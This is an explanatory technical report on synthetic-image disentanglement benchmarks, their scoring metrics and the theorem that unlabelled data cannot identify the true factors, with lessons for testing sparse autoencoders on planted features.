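# Disentanglement benchmarks on synthetic images and their lessons for testing sparse autoencoders

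## The task, the image datasets and the two kinds of autoencoder

A disentanglement benchmark is a collection of images whose underlying factors are known, such as the shape, size and position of an object. Researchers use it to test whether a neural network trained on the images without labels can find those factors separately. Most of this work dates from about 2017 to 2020. Researchers who study language models now run a similar test on sparse autoencoders, using artificial network activations instead of images. The older results matter for these newer tests because, in 2019, a theorem and a study of more than 12,000 trained models showed that the images alone cannot settle which factors are the true ones, and that scores depended heavily on random seeds and settings.

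The standard example of such a benchmark is *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), a set of 64 by 64 pixel images that each show one white shape on a black background. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart, and it has one of 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. The set contains every combination exactly once, without noise, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. (It lists colour as a sixth factor, but the colour is always white.) We therefore know the five values that define each image. Matthey and colleagues describe the set as a "unit test", a programming term for a small check whose correct result is known in advance.

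### Factors, images and codes

The 2019 study, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues), assumes that data arises in two steps. The first step draws the factors of variation $\mathbf{z} = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, the quantities behind the image, at random. The factors are independent, so their joint probability is the product $p(\mathbf{z}) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, and knowing that the shape is a heart tells us nothing about its position. The second step draws an image $\mathbf{x}$ from a distribution $P(\mathbf{x}|\mathbf{z})$. For dSprites, this step is a deterministic drawing program. During training, the network receives only $\mathbf{x}$, not $\mathbf{z}$.

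The network computes a code from each image. The code is a short list of numbers, each called a latent. The papers often use $\mathbf{z}$ for the code too, so this report uses $\mathbf{r}$ to avoid confusion. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that no formal definition of "disentangled" is generally accepted. The working idea is that, in a disentangled code, a change in one factor of variation changes one latent.

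Images of a heart that changes only in position have two factors, the horizontal position $z_1$ and the vertical position $z_2$. A code with $r_1 = z_1$ and $r_2 = z_2$ is disentangled, because moving the heart to the right changes only $r_1$. Turning the axes of the code by 45 degrees gives $r_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $r_2 = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. This new code is entangled, because the same movement changes both latents. It has still lost no information, since the two latents determine the heart's position and a good enough program could redraw the image from them.

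### The variational autoencoder

Nearly all the methods that researchers tried on these images are versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced. An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together: an encoder that turns an image into a code, and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. In a variational autoencoder the code is slightly random. For each latent the encoder computes a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$, and the decoder receives $r_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$, where $\epsilon_j$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. Training maximises the following objective function, averaged over the images:

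$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\mathbf{r}|\mathbf{x})}[\log p(\mathbf{x}|\mathbf{r})] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(\mathbf{r}|\mathbf{x}) \,\|\, p(\mathbf{r}))$$

Here $q(\mathbf{r}|\mathbf{x})$ is the encoder's distribution over codes for the image $\mathbf{x}$, and $p(\mathbf{r})$ is the prior, a fixed reference distribution in which every latent is an independent standard normal variable. The expression before the minus sign, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder assigns high probability to the original pixels given the noisy code. The other expression is the KL term, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

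The KL term penalizes the encoder for passing information through the latents. For a single latent with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. If the encoder gives mean 0 and spread 1 for every image, the penalty is zero, but the latent is only noise and the decoder can learn nothing from it. For a latent to carry information, its mean has to differ between images or its spread has to shrink, and both raise the penalty. A latent with mean 2 and spread 0.1 has a penalty of about 3.8 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). After training, researchers usually drop the noise and take the vector of means as the code.

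### Six changes to the objective

The 2019 study compared six variants of this objective. For each, it varied the regularisation strength, which controls how strongly the extra pressure acts on the code. It kept the other settings fixed, including the code size of ten latents.

The simplest variant is β-VAE, from Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*. It multiplies the KL term by a number β:

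$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\mathbf{r}|\mathbf{x})}[\log p(\mathbf{x}|\mathbf{r})] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(\mathbf{r}|\mathbf{x}) \,\|\, p(\mathbf{r}))$$

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. A β above 1 penalizes information in the latents more heavily, so the network has to find a more compact code. On the shapes of dSprites, Higgins and colleagues found that a network with β = 4 represented horizontal position, vertical position and size with one latent each and rotation with two, whereas in the ordinary VAE every latent but one mixed at least two factors. They added that the latents are not guaranteed to match the factors a person would name, although they very often did in their runs. A higher β often makes the reconstruction blurrier.

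*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) offers a hypothesis for why penalizing information in the latents would lead to separate latents for separate factors. Factors differ in how much they help the reconstruction. An error of a few pixels in position greatly worsens the match with the original image, so it helps most to encode position first, and size or rotation later. The network therefore does best with a different precision for each factor, and because the encoder's noise is independent from latent to latent, it can only set different precisions by using different latents. The paper's smallest demonstration, similar to the moving heart, uses images of a blurry blob at various places on a black canvas. An ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four latents, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two.

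AnnealedVAE, from the same paper, turns the hypothesis into a training schedule. It replaces the KL term with $\gamma\,|D_{\mathrm{KL}} - C|$, which penalises any departure from a target amount of information $C$, and raises $C$ slowly during training so that the network can learn one factor at a time. Burgess and colleagues checked the expected order with a simplified model. Below 5 nats it encoded only position. Size was visible in the reconstructions at 7.3 nats, shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8. Because this model received the true factors as input, the result is evidence about the order in which factors become worth encoding, but not about whether a network can find them in raw pixels.

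Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, objected that β-VAE penalises too much. Averaged over all images, the KL term splits into two parts:

$$I(\mathbf{x};\mathbf{r}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(\mathbf{r}) \,\|\, p(\mathbf{r}))$$

The mutual information $I(\mathbf{x};\mathbf{r})$ measures how much the code reveals about the image, and $q(\mathbf{r})$ is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. A large β pushes $q(\mathbf{r})$ towards independent latents, as intended, but it also removes information about the image from the code, which mostly harms the reconstruction. FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts a separate penalty on the total correlation of the code.

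Total correlation measures how strongly the latents depend on one another across the dataset. Shuffling each latent's values separately among the images produces scrambled codes, which keep each latent's range of values but remove every link between latents. The total correlation is the KL divergence of the real codes from the scrambled ones, and it is zero exactly when the latents are independent. Calculating it exactly would require a pass through the entire dataset each time, so FactorVAE trains an additional network to tell real codes from scrambled ones and estimates the total correlation from its outputs. β-TCVAE penalises the same quantity but estimates it directly from samples, with a known bias but no additional network.

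The last two variants, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II, use covariance, a cruder measure of dependence. Both add a penalty that pushes the covariance matrix of the latents towards the identity matrix, so that each latent has variance 1 and no two latents correlate. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty to the encoder's means, and DIP-VAE-II applies it to the noisy codes. Covariance measures only linear relations. If one latent is distributed symmetrically around zero and another is its square, their covariance is zero even though the first fully determines the second.

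All six methods aim for latents that vary independently, and they differ mainly in how they encourage this. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, explain the intuition behind β-VAE and AnnealedVAE, which is that the true factors should be the most efficient description of the image. The inventors of these methods knew that independence alone is not enough. Kim and Mnih point out that a code which ignores the image entirely has a total correlation of zero. Higgins and colleagues make the more worrying point that older statistical techniques such as principal component analysis are also meant to find independent coordinates, but these generally do not match the factors.

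### The seven image sets

Besides dSprites, the 2019 study used three altered copies of it and three sets of images of three-dimensional objects. In the altered copies, the factors no longer fully determine the image, because each image also has a randomly chosen, unlabelled colour or background.

| Image set | Labelled factors of variation | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape, size, orientation, horizontal position, vertical position | white shape on black |
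| Color-dSprites | same five | shape in a random colour |
| Noisy-dSprites | same five | white shape on random noise |
| Scream-dSprites | same five | shape on a random, recoloured patch of Munch's painting *The Scream*, with the colours inverted inside the shape |
| Cars3D | car model, elevation, azimuth | computer renderings of cars |
| SmallNORB | category, elevation, azimuth, lighting | toys in front of a camera |
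| Shapes3D | floor colour, wall colour, object colour, object size, object shape, viewing angle | one object in a simple room |

Elevation is the height of the viewpoint, and azimuth is the angle around the object. Like dSprites, Shapes3D (Burgess and Kim, 2018, *3D Shapes Dataset*) has one image for every combination of its factor values. It has 10 floor colours, 10 wall colours, 10 object colours, 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 angles, which give 480,000 images.

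Sources differ on the makeup of the other two object datasets, Cars3D and SmallNORB. Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, report that Cars3D has 17,568 images of 199 car models. But galilai-group's *Source code for stable_datasets.images.cars3d* lists 183 car types, 24 azimuths and 4 elevations, which multiply to exactly 17,568. For SmallNORB, Gondal and colleagues count five factors, while *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) names the four in the table. The fifth is probably the individual toy. SmallNORB has 50 toys in 5 categories, and showing each toy under 6 lightings, 9 elevations and 18 azimuths gives the dataset's 48,600 images. A network trained on SmallNORB therefore has to handle differences between individual toys that the four-factor list omits.

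The true factors behind ordinary photographs are unknown, so the only check is to move one latent at a time and look at how the decoded image changes. Kim and Mnih found this useful for spotting a failure but impractical for comparing methods, since a person would have to look through many images, seeds and stages of training, and would judge subjectively. The factors in dSprites are known, so an experimenter can hold the size fixed, vary everything else, and compute which latent stays constant. Synthetic images are also easy to generate, and the experimenter can make their factors truly independent. Gondal and colleagues acknowledge that researchers solved a simplified problem and hoped their conclusions would carry over to real images.

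Kim and Mnih acknowledged that the simplified problem was unrealistic. Their definition of disentanglement excludes factors that correlate or form a hierarchy, and most real data has both. They defended studying the easy case on the grounds that the methods did not yet work reliably even there.

### Sparse autoencoders and planted features

Researchers who study language models also lack a true list of the concepts a model represents. A language model turns text into activation vectors, long lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. A single number in a vector rarely has a clear meaning on its own. Many researchers assume that the model represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of these vectors. If so, an activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the features active at that moment.

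A vector with 768 numbers has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than that. It can fit them in by letting the directions overlap a little, which researchers call superposition. In a plane, for example, three directions can be 120 degrees apart. None is perpendicular to another, so a measurement along one also picks up part of the other two. This overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at once. Hundreds of dimensions leave much more room, since even randomly chosen directions are nearly perpendicular.

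A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing this overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write its encoder and decoder as

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder subtracts a constant vector from the activation $\mathbf{a}$, multiplies by a matrix, adds another constant vector, and applies a simple function σ that sets many of the results to zero. One common choice of σ sets every negative value to zero, and another keeps only the $k$ largest values. The result is $\mathbf{f}$, a list of latents that is typically much longer than $\mathbf{a}$. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a learned direction, and the decoder adds up the columns whose latents are active, each weighted by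 its latent. Training minimises the squared error $\|\mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}}\|^2$ and, in the basic version, a penalty on the sum of the latents' sizes, which keeps most of them at zero.

Suppose the decoder now holds a few thousand directions. Are they the features that the language model uses? For a real model nobody can look up the answer, so researchers plant one. They choose a set of directions $\mathbf{d}_1, \dots, \mathbf{d}_N$, pick at random which few are active and with what strengths $c_i$, and add them up:

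$$\mathbf{a} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is an optional constant vector. The sparse autoencoder receives only the finished vectors $\mathbf{a}$. Afterwards the experimenters compare its learned directions with the planted ones. In the standard version of SynthSAEBench there are 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, and on average 34 of them are active in any one vector.

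This is the same two-step model as in dSprites, with the strengths $c_i$ in place of the factors and the synthetic activation in place of the image. In both tests, an autoencoder trains on the observations alone, and the experimenter uses the ground truth only for scoring. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a sparse autoencoder that fails on data designed to suit it is unlikely to work on a real language model. Kim and Mnih defended simple images with much the same argument.

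The ground truth is structured differently in the image datasets and in synthetic activations. Every dSprites image has a value for all five factors, and a complicated drawing process turns those values into pixels. A synthetic activation is a weighted sum of a tiny fraction of the planted features. The training objectives differ accordingly, rewarding latents that vary independently in the image methods and codes with few active latents in the sparse autoencoder.

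## How a disentanglement score is computed, and whether the scores agree

A disentanglement metric compares a network's code with the true factor values and reduces the comparison to a single number, usually between 0 and 1. Locatello and colleagues implemented six such metrics for the 2019 study: BetaVAE, FactorVAE, the Mutual Information Gap (MIG), Modularity, DCI Disentanglement and SAP. (Two of them share a name with a training method because the same papers introduced both.)

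A code can depart from "one latent per factor" in two ways. A latent may mix several factors, for example by rising both when the heart moves right and when it grows. Or a factor may be spread over several latents, for example if three latents all change with the heart's size and nothing else. A code can have either fault alone or both, as the code with its axes turned by 45 degrees does. Each of the six metrics is designed to measure only one of these faults.

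### Metrics that hold one factor fixed

The BetaVAE metric, from Higgins and colleagues, relies on the idea that a latent representing only size should not differ between two images of the same size. The test picks a factor and a value for it at random, then draws 64 pairs of images that all have this value but vary in every other factor. For each latent, it averages the absolute difference within the pairs. With ten latents, this gives a list of ten numbers, which is labelled with the fixed factor. A linear classifier trains on 10,000 of these lists to predict the label, and its accuracy on 5,000 new lists is the score. With five factors, guessing would give 20%.

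A code can get a perfect score on this test even if it ignores one factor. Suppose there are five factors, and the code has a clean latent for each of the first four but ignores the fifth. When none of the four latents stays constant, the fixed factor must be the fifth, so the classifier can still be right every time.

The FactorVAE metric, from Kim and Mnih, removes this loophole. It draws 64 images with one factor fixed, divides each latent's variance across them by its variance over the whole dataset, and keeps only the index of the latent with the smallest ratio. Given that index, the classifier predicts the factor that was most often fixed in training when that latent had the smallest ratio. If the same latent varies least both when size is fixed and when horizontal position is fixed, the classifier makes the same prediction in both cases and must get one wrong, so mixing lowers the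 score. Spreading does not lower it, because two latents that both represent size both lead to the prediction "size".

Even so, both metrics can miss obvious mixing. If the axes of the moving heart's code are turned by 30 degrees instead of 45, both latents depend on both coordinates. But the first latent varies less than the second when the horizontal position is fixed, and more when the vertical position is fixed. A classifier can identify the fixed coordinate by which latent varies less, so this entangled code gets a perfect score on both metrics. At exactly 45 degrees, the two latents vary equally and the accuracy drops to 50%.

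The same thing happens in larger codes. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, built codes from formulas, without training a network, so that they knew exactly how each latent depended on the factors. In one code, every latent was an equal blend of two factors, but the code still got a perfect score on the BetaVAE metric because each factor had its own pair of latents, which was enough for the classifier. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) reports a similar result for a rotated code that mixes the factors but loses no information. That code scored 0.96 on BetaVAE, but only 0.17 on MIG and 0.40 on DCI Disentanglement.

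Both metrics also require many images that share one chosen factor value, which a set of labelled images may not provide. Such images are easy to obtain from dSprites and Shapes3D, which contain every combination of factor values, but often impossible to obtain elsewhere.

### Metrics that tabulate latents against factors

The other four metrics need only a random sample of images with their factor values, and the 2019 study used 10,000 images. Each metric builds a table of how strongly every latent is linked to every factor, then summarises it as one number.

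MIG, which Chen and colleagues introduced in the same paper as β-TCVAE, fills the table with mutual information, the number of bits that a latent reveals about a factor. This cannot exceed the factor's entropy, which is the number of bits needed to specify its value. A factor with four equally common values has an entropy of 2 bits. For each factor, MIG takes the gap between the two most informative latents:

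$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(z_k)}\Big(I(r_{j_k};z_k)-\max_{j\neq j_k} I(r_j;z_k)\Big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of factors, $H(z_k)$ is the entropy of factor $k$, $I(r_j;z_k)$ is the mutual information between latent $j$ and factor $k$, and $j_k$ is the latent with the most information about that factor.

Suppose a factor has 2 bits of entropy, and its two best latents carry 1.5 and 0.3 bits about it. The gap is (1.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.6. If both latents carry 0.8 bits, the gap is 0, however much they reveal together. So MIG penalises spreading a factor over several latents, but not mixing several factors in one latent. For example, suppose size and horizontal position each have 2 bits of entropy. If a single latent carries 1.5 bits about each, and no other latent carries more than 0.3 bits about either, both factors still score at least 0.6.

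Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP) uses the same kind of gap as MIG. Kumar and colleagues, who also introduced DIP-VAE, proposed it. SAP uses a linear classifier to predict each factor from each latent alone. The score is the difference in accuracy between the best and second-best latents for each factor, averaged over the factors. Like MIG, it penalises spreading one factor across several latents but not mixing several factors in one latent.

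Modularity, from Ridgeway and Mozer, uses the mutual information table too, but goes through it latent by latent. If $\theta_j$ is the largest amount of information that latent $j$ carries about any factor, the latent's score is

$$1-\frac{\sum_{k \neq k^*} I(r_j;z_k)^2}{\theta_j^2\,(K-1)}$$

where $k^*$ is the factor it carries most about. The final score is the average over all latents. A latent that informs us about one factor only gets 1. With five factors, a latent that carries one bit about each of two factors and nothing about the others gets 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, which is rather generous for a latent that mixes two factors equally.

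DCI Disentanglement, from Eastwood and Williams, is stricter. In the 2019 study, an ensemble of decision trees learned to predict each factor from the whole code, and the table recorded how much the trees relied on each latent. For each latent, the metric scales these importances to shares $p_k$ that sum to 1, then computes $1 + \sum_k p_k \log_K p_k$. If the trees use the latent from the last example equally for two of the five factors, it scores about 0.57 instead of 0.75. The final score weights each latent by its total importance, so latents that the trees ignore do not count. Eastwood and Williams also defined DCI Completeness, which penalises spreading a factor over several latents, but the 2019 study did not use it.

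| Metric | Ground truth it needs | Penalises a latent that mixes factors | Penalises a factor spread over several latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | images with a chosen factor held fixed | intended to, but often fails | no |
| FactorVAE | images with a chosen factor held fixed | yes, but can miss it | no |
| MIG | labelled sample | no | yes |
| Modularity | labelled sample | yes, mildly | no |
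| DCI Disentanglement | labelled sample | yes | no |
| SAP | labelled sample | no | yes |

### How far the metrics agree

Locatello and colleagues applied all six metrics to their trained models and compared the resulting rankings. All the metrics except Modularity correlated with one another. The correlation was strong on dSprites, Color-dSprites and Scream-dSprites, and mild on the other four datasets. BetaVAE correlated particularly closely with FactorVAE, as did MIG with DCI Disentanglement.

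We would expect the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores to agree, because they are computed from almost the same test. The agreement between MIG and DCI Disentanglement is more surprising, because they penalise different faults. Judging by the definitions, MIG should agree most closely with SAP.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a longer follow-up, partly explains this. It covers more than 14,000 models and separates the two steps of the tabulating metrics by combining each way of filling in the table with each way of summarising it. When the table was the same, MIG, SAP and DCI Completeness ranked the models very similarly, and DCI Disentanglement agreed with them less, as their definitions would suggest. MIG and SAP had looked less alike in the original comparison because they start from different tables. SAP's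 classifiers find many extra weak links between latents and factors, which Locatello and colleagues suspect come from chance correlations and problems in fitting the classifiers.

The metrics also look more alike than they are because of the codes the trained models learned. These codes tended either to give each factor its own latent or to mix several factors together across several latents. The first kind has neither mixing nor spreading and the second has both, so a metric for mixing and a metric for spreading give similar rankings. The rankings would differ if some codes spread one factor over several latents without mixing in other factors, but these methods seldom learned such codes. I therefore would not expect the correlations to hold for a new method that learns a different kind of code.

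The way of filling in the table matters a lot in its own right. For one model trained on Shapes3D, the decision trees indicated that object colour and object size were the most entangled factors, while mutual information pointed to viewing angle and wall colour. Changing the table also changed the ranking of the models, more so for the DCI and Modularity summaries than for those of MIG and SAP. Sampling noise in the evaluation is not a likely explanation, because computing the scores twice with 10,000 examples gave similar rankings. (With 100 examples the rankings were much less stable.)

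Two other Shapes3D models, one using FactorVAE and the other DIP-VAE-I, show how much the scores can disagree for individual networks. The models looked about equally disentangled when Locatello and colleagues moved one latent at a time and inspected the decoded images. The FactorVAE model scored higher on MIG (0.66 versus 0.33) but lower on DCI Disentanglement (0.77 versus 0.94).

### Codes that get the wrong verdict

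It is hard to tell which metric is right on codes from real networks, because nobody knows exactly what those codes should score. Carbonneau and colleagues avoided this problem by constructing a code that copies each factor into two latents. This code scored 0 on MIG and SAP and 1 on DCI Disentanglement and Modularity. Using four copies changed none of these scores, so a MIG of 0 does not show how many latents a factor is spread across.

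Whether spreading is a fault depends on the factor. If a single latent represents an angle, its value has to jump when the object completes a full turn, although the image hardly changes. Two latents that hold the sine and the cosine avoid the jump. Carbonneau and colleagues also tested this code, and it scored 0 on MIG. I think that score is wrong for such factors. The case is realistic, since the β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues also used two latents for rotation. Carbonneau and colleagues argue more generally that avoiding mixing matters more in practice than avoiding spreading.

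Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, give an example in which a score falls although the code seems to improve. Their imaginary dataset contains blue squares, blue circles, yellow squares and yellow circles. The first latent is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles, and random for the other two, so it predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy. It carries 0.189 bits about each factor. The second latent is noise and carries no information about either, so MIG is 0.189.

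Suppose the second latent now predicts shape with 70% accuracy, which gives 0.119 bits of mutual information. The code would now be disentangled if its first latent stopped representing shape, whereas before, the second latent also had to learn shape. Yet the gap for shape shrinks to 0.07, MIG drops to about 0.13, and SAP drops from 0.25 to 0.15.

MIG falls here, as its definition requires, because shape is spread over more latents than before. The objection is that MIG can rank two imperfect codes in the wrong order, and nearly all trained codes are imperfect. Mahon and colleagues report that DCI falls too, but their figure averages DCI Disentanglement with DCI Completeness. The disentanglement part alone, which the 2019 study used, rises from 0 to about 0.24 when calculated from their mutual information values. So this example counts against MIG and SAP but not DCI Disentanglement.

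The fix that Mahon and colleagues propose is to match every factor to a different latent, choosing the matching with the highest total mutual information. (The mean correlation coefficient, a common score for sparse autoencoders, uses a similar one-to-one matching.)

Their other criticism is that a table of latent-factor pairs cannot show what several latents encode jointly. Suppose two latents are each 0 or 1 at random, and a factor is 1 exactly when they differ. Neither latent alone carries any information about the factor, but the two together determine it. If a third latent encoded the same factor by itself, the copy encoded jointly by the first two would not affect the MIG score.

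Mahon and colleagues looked for hidden copies in trained networks by removing the latent matched to each factor and training a small network to predict the factor from the remaining latents. For β-VAE on Shapes3D, the average accuracy dropped by only 8 percentage points, from 99.8%. Most of the information was therefore also available in the other latents. The experiment doesn't distinguish information hidden in combinations of latents from ordinary duplicates, which a table of pairs can detect.

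DCI also has problems, which depend on the implementation. Carbonneau and colleagues found that codes of pure noise scored more than 0.3 when DCI used a linear predictor instead of decision trees. They still recommend DCI with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) as the best all-round choice, although it is slow and needs careful tuning. Locatello and colleagues also favour the DCI summary, ideally computed on both the tree-based table and the mutual information table.

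*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) argued that a metric should at least give high scores to every disentangled code and low scores to every entangled one, and that the existing metrics fail these two requirements. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) found that several metrics, including SAP, do not reliably measure even the single property each one targets.

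### What disagreement does to a leaderboard

Readers use leaderboard scores to decide which method to adopt, and an experiment by Locatello and colleagues shows how much that decision depends on the metric. They picked the setting that scored highest on one metric with one seed, then compared it with a randomly chosen model on another seed. On the same dataset and metric, the chosen setting did at least as well as the random model in 80.7% of trials. On the same dataset but a different metric, this fell to 62.6%. Random choice would give about 50%, so most of the advantage disappears when the metric changes, even though the metrics correlate.

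In a test closer to everyday practice, Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAE with 36 combinations of β and code size on Cars3D and again on SmallNORB, then ranked the resulting models by each metric. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of metrics gave roughly opposite orders. Researchers tuning the same method on the same images could therefore choose different models depending on which metric they used.

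The choice of metric may also favour particular methods. Four of the six metrics come from papers that introduced one of the competing methods: BetaVAE with β-VAE, FactorVAE with the method of that name, MIG with β-TCVAE, and SAP with DIP-VAE. Carbonneau and colleagues note that researchers often propose a new metric with a new method, to highlight benefits that older metrics miss. This need not be dishonest, but a method's win on a metric its inventors designed is weak evidence that the method is better.

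Averaging the metrics would not solve the problem, because the average depends on how many metrics for each fault are included. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for mixing, spreading and recoverability for each factor. Without scores for each factor, a model that fails completely on orientation can get the same score as one that is slightly wrong on every factor.

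## Why unlabelled data cannot show which factors are the true ones

All six metrics compare a code with factor values that the experimenter already has. The network is given only the images, so we can ask whether the images determine the factors before asking how well a method finds them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it, apart from harmless changes such as a different order or scale.

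Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a small example of parameters that data cannot identify. A computer simulates a coin flip by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and shows heads if the number is above zero. Heads comes up 84.1% of the time whether μ and σ are both 1 or both 2. A million flips would let us estimate the ratio μ/σ precisely, but no number of flips can distinguish the two settings. A better estimation method would not help either, because in this model the probability of heads depends only on μ/σ.

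Theorem 1 of the 2019 study puts the factors behind an image in the same position as μ and σ.

### The theorem

Suppose there are $d > 1$ factors, and they are independent with a joint density $p(\mathbf{z}) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Locatello and colleagues prove that there are then infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$, from the set of possible factor values onto itself, with two properties:

$$\frac{\partial f_i(\mathbf{u})}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } \mathbf{u}, \qquad P(\mathbf{z} \leq \mathbf{u}) = P(f(\mathbf{z}) \leq \mathbf{u}) \ \text{ for all } \mathbf{u}$$

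The first property means that a small change in any one factor changes every coordinate of $f(\mathbf{z})$, so the two sets of coordinates are completely entangled. ("Almost every" allows exceptions with probability zero.) The second means that $f(\mathbf{z})$ has the same distribution as $\mathbf{z}$, so its coordinates are also independent.

Some ways of mixing the factors can be detected because they make the latents depend on each other. For example, if the position of the moving heart from the first section is uniform over a square, turning the axes of the code by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. When $r_1$ is at its largest, $r_2$ has to be 0, so a penalty on total correlation could in principle detect the turn. The cruder penalties of DIP-VAE could not, because the covariance of the two latents is still zero. The proof constructs a mixing that no test of independence can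 detect.

### The proof, with numbers

The one familiar distribution that survives any turn of the axes is the standard normal distribution with independent coordinates. Its density depends only on the distance from the origin, and turns and reflections leave distances alone. The proof therefore converts the factors to normal variables, mixes them there, and converts them back:

$$f(\mathbf{u}) = g^{-1}\big(h^{-1}(A\,h(g(\mathbf{u})))\big)$$

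The map $g$ replaces each factor value with its percentile, $g_i(\mathbf{u}) = P(z_i \leq u_i)$, which makes every factor uniform between 0 and 1. The map $h$ replaces each percentile with the corresponding value of a standard normal variable, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.841 becomes 1. Both maps act on each coordinate separately. Only $A$, an orthogonal matrix (one that preserves distances) with no zero entries, mixes the coordinates. The inverse maps then restore each factor's original range and distribution, again one coordinate at a time.

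To see that every factor now affects every coordinate, write $T_i$ for the combined conversion of factor $i$ to a normal variable. Then

$$f_i(\mathbf{u}) = T_i^{-1}\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,T_j(u_j)\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial u_j} = A_{ij}\,\frac{T_j'(u_j)}{T_i'(f_i(\mathbf{u}))}$$

The slopes $T'$ are nonzero almost everywhere because each conversion is strictly increasing, and $A_{ij}$ is nonzero by choice.

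It remains to find suitable matrices. Locatello and colleagues use Householder matrices, which reflect space in a plane through the origin. They choose a number α between 0 and 0.5, set $v_1 = \sqrt{\alpha}$ and every other $v_i = \sqrt{(1-\alpha)/(d-1)}$, and take $A = I - 2\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^T$. For two factors and α = 0.2, $\mathbf{v}$ is about (0.447, 0.894) and

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

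The published proof gives the off-diagonal entries as $-v_i v_j$, which leaves out a factor of 2. With −0.4 in place of −0.8 the matrix would not be orthogonal, but the error doesn't affect the argument. In two dimensions, the limits on α exclude two harmless cases. At α = 0 the matrix would only flip the sign of one factor, and at α = 0.5 it would only swap the factors and flip both signs. Every value in between mixes the factors, which gives the infinite family.

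If the factors are already standard normal, the conversions do nothing and $f$ is simply multiplication by $A$. The factor values (1, 0) become (0.6, −0.8), which is the same distance from the origin and therefore has the same probability density. For uniform factors, all the steps are needed:

| Factor values | As normal values | After multiplying by $A$ | Back to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.841) | (0, 1) | (−0.8, −0.6) | (0.212, 0.274) |
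| (0.841, 0.841) | (1, 1) | (−0.2, −1.4) | (0.421, 0.081) |

Only the first factor differs between the two rows, but both of the final coordinates do.

### Two drawing programs that make the same images

Suppose the two uniform factors are the heart's position, as a fraction of the way across and a fraction of the way up. An ordinary drawing program takes the values (0.5, 0.841) and draws a heart in the middle, near the top. A second program first applies $f$ to its input and then draws the same way. Reflecting twice returns every point to where it started, so $f$ sends (0.212, 0.274) back to (0.5, 0.841). The second program therefore draws the same heart when it receives (0.212, 0.274).

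Feed both programs with independent uniform numbers. The numbers that reach the drawing step have the same distribution in both cases, so the programs produce every image with the same probability. In symbols, let $D$ be the drawing step and $\hat{\mathbf{z}} = f(\mathbf{z})$ the factors of the second program. For every image $\mathbf{x}$,

$$\Pr\big[D(f(\hat{\mathbf{z}})) = \mathbf{x}\big] = \Pr\big[D(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{x}\big] = P(\mathbf{x})$$

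A code that gives each coordinate of $\mathbf{z}$ its own latent is disentangled if the first program made the images. If the second program made them, the same code is completely entangled, because changing one coordinate of $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ moves the heart both sideways and vertically. The images alone do not show which program made them, so the code from any method that receives only images must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two programs.

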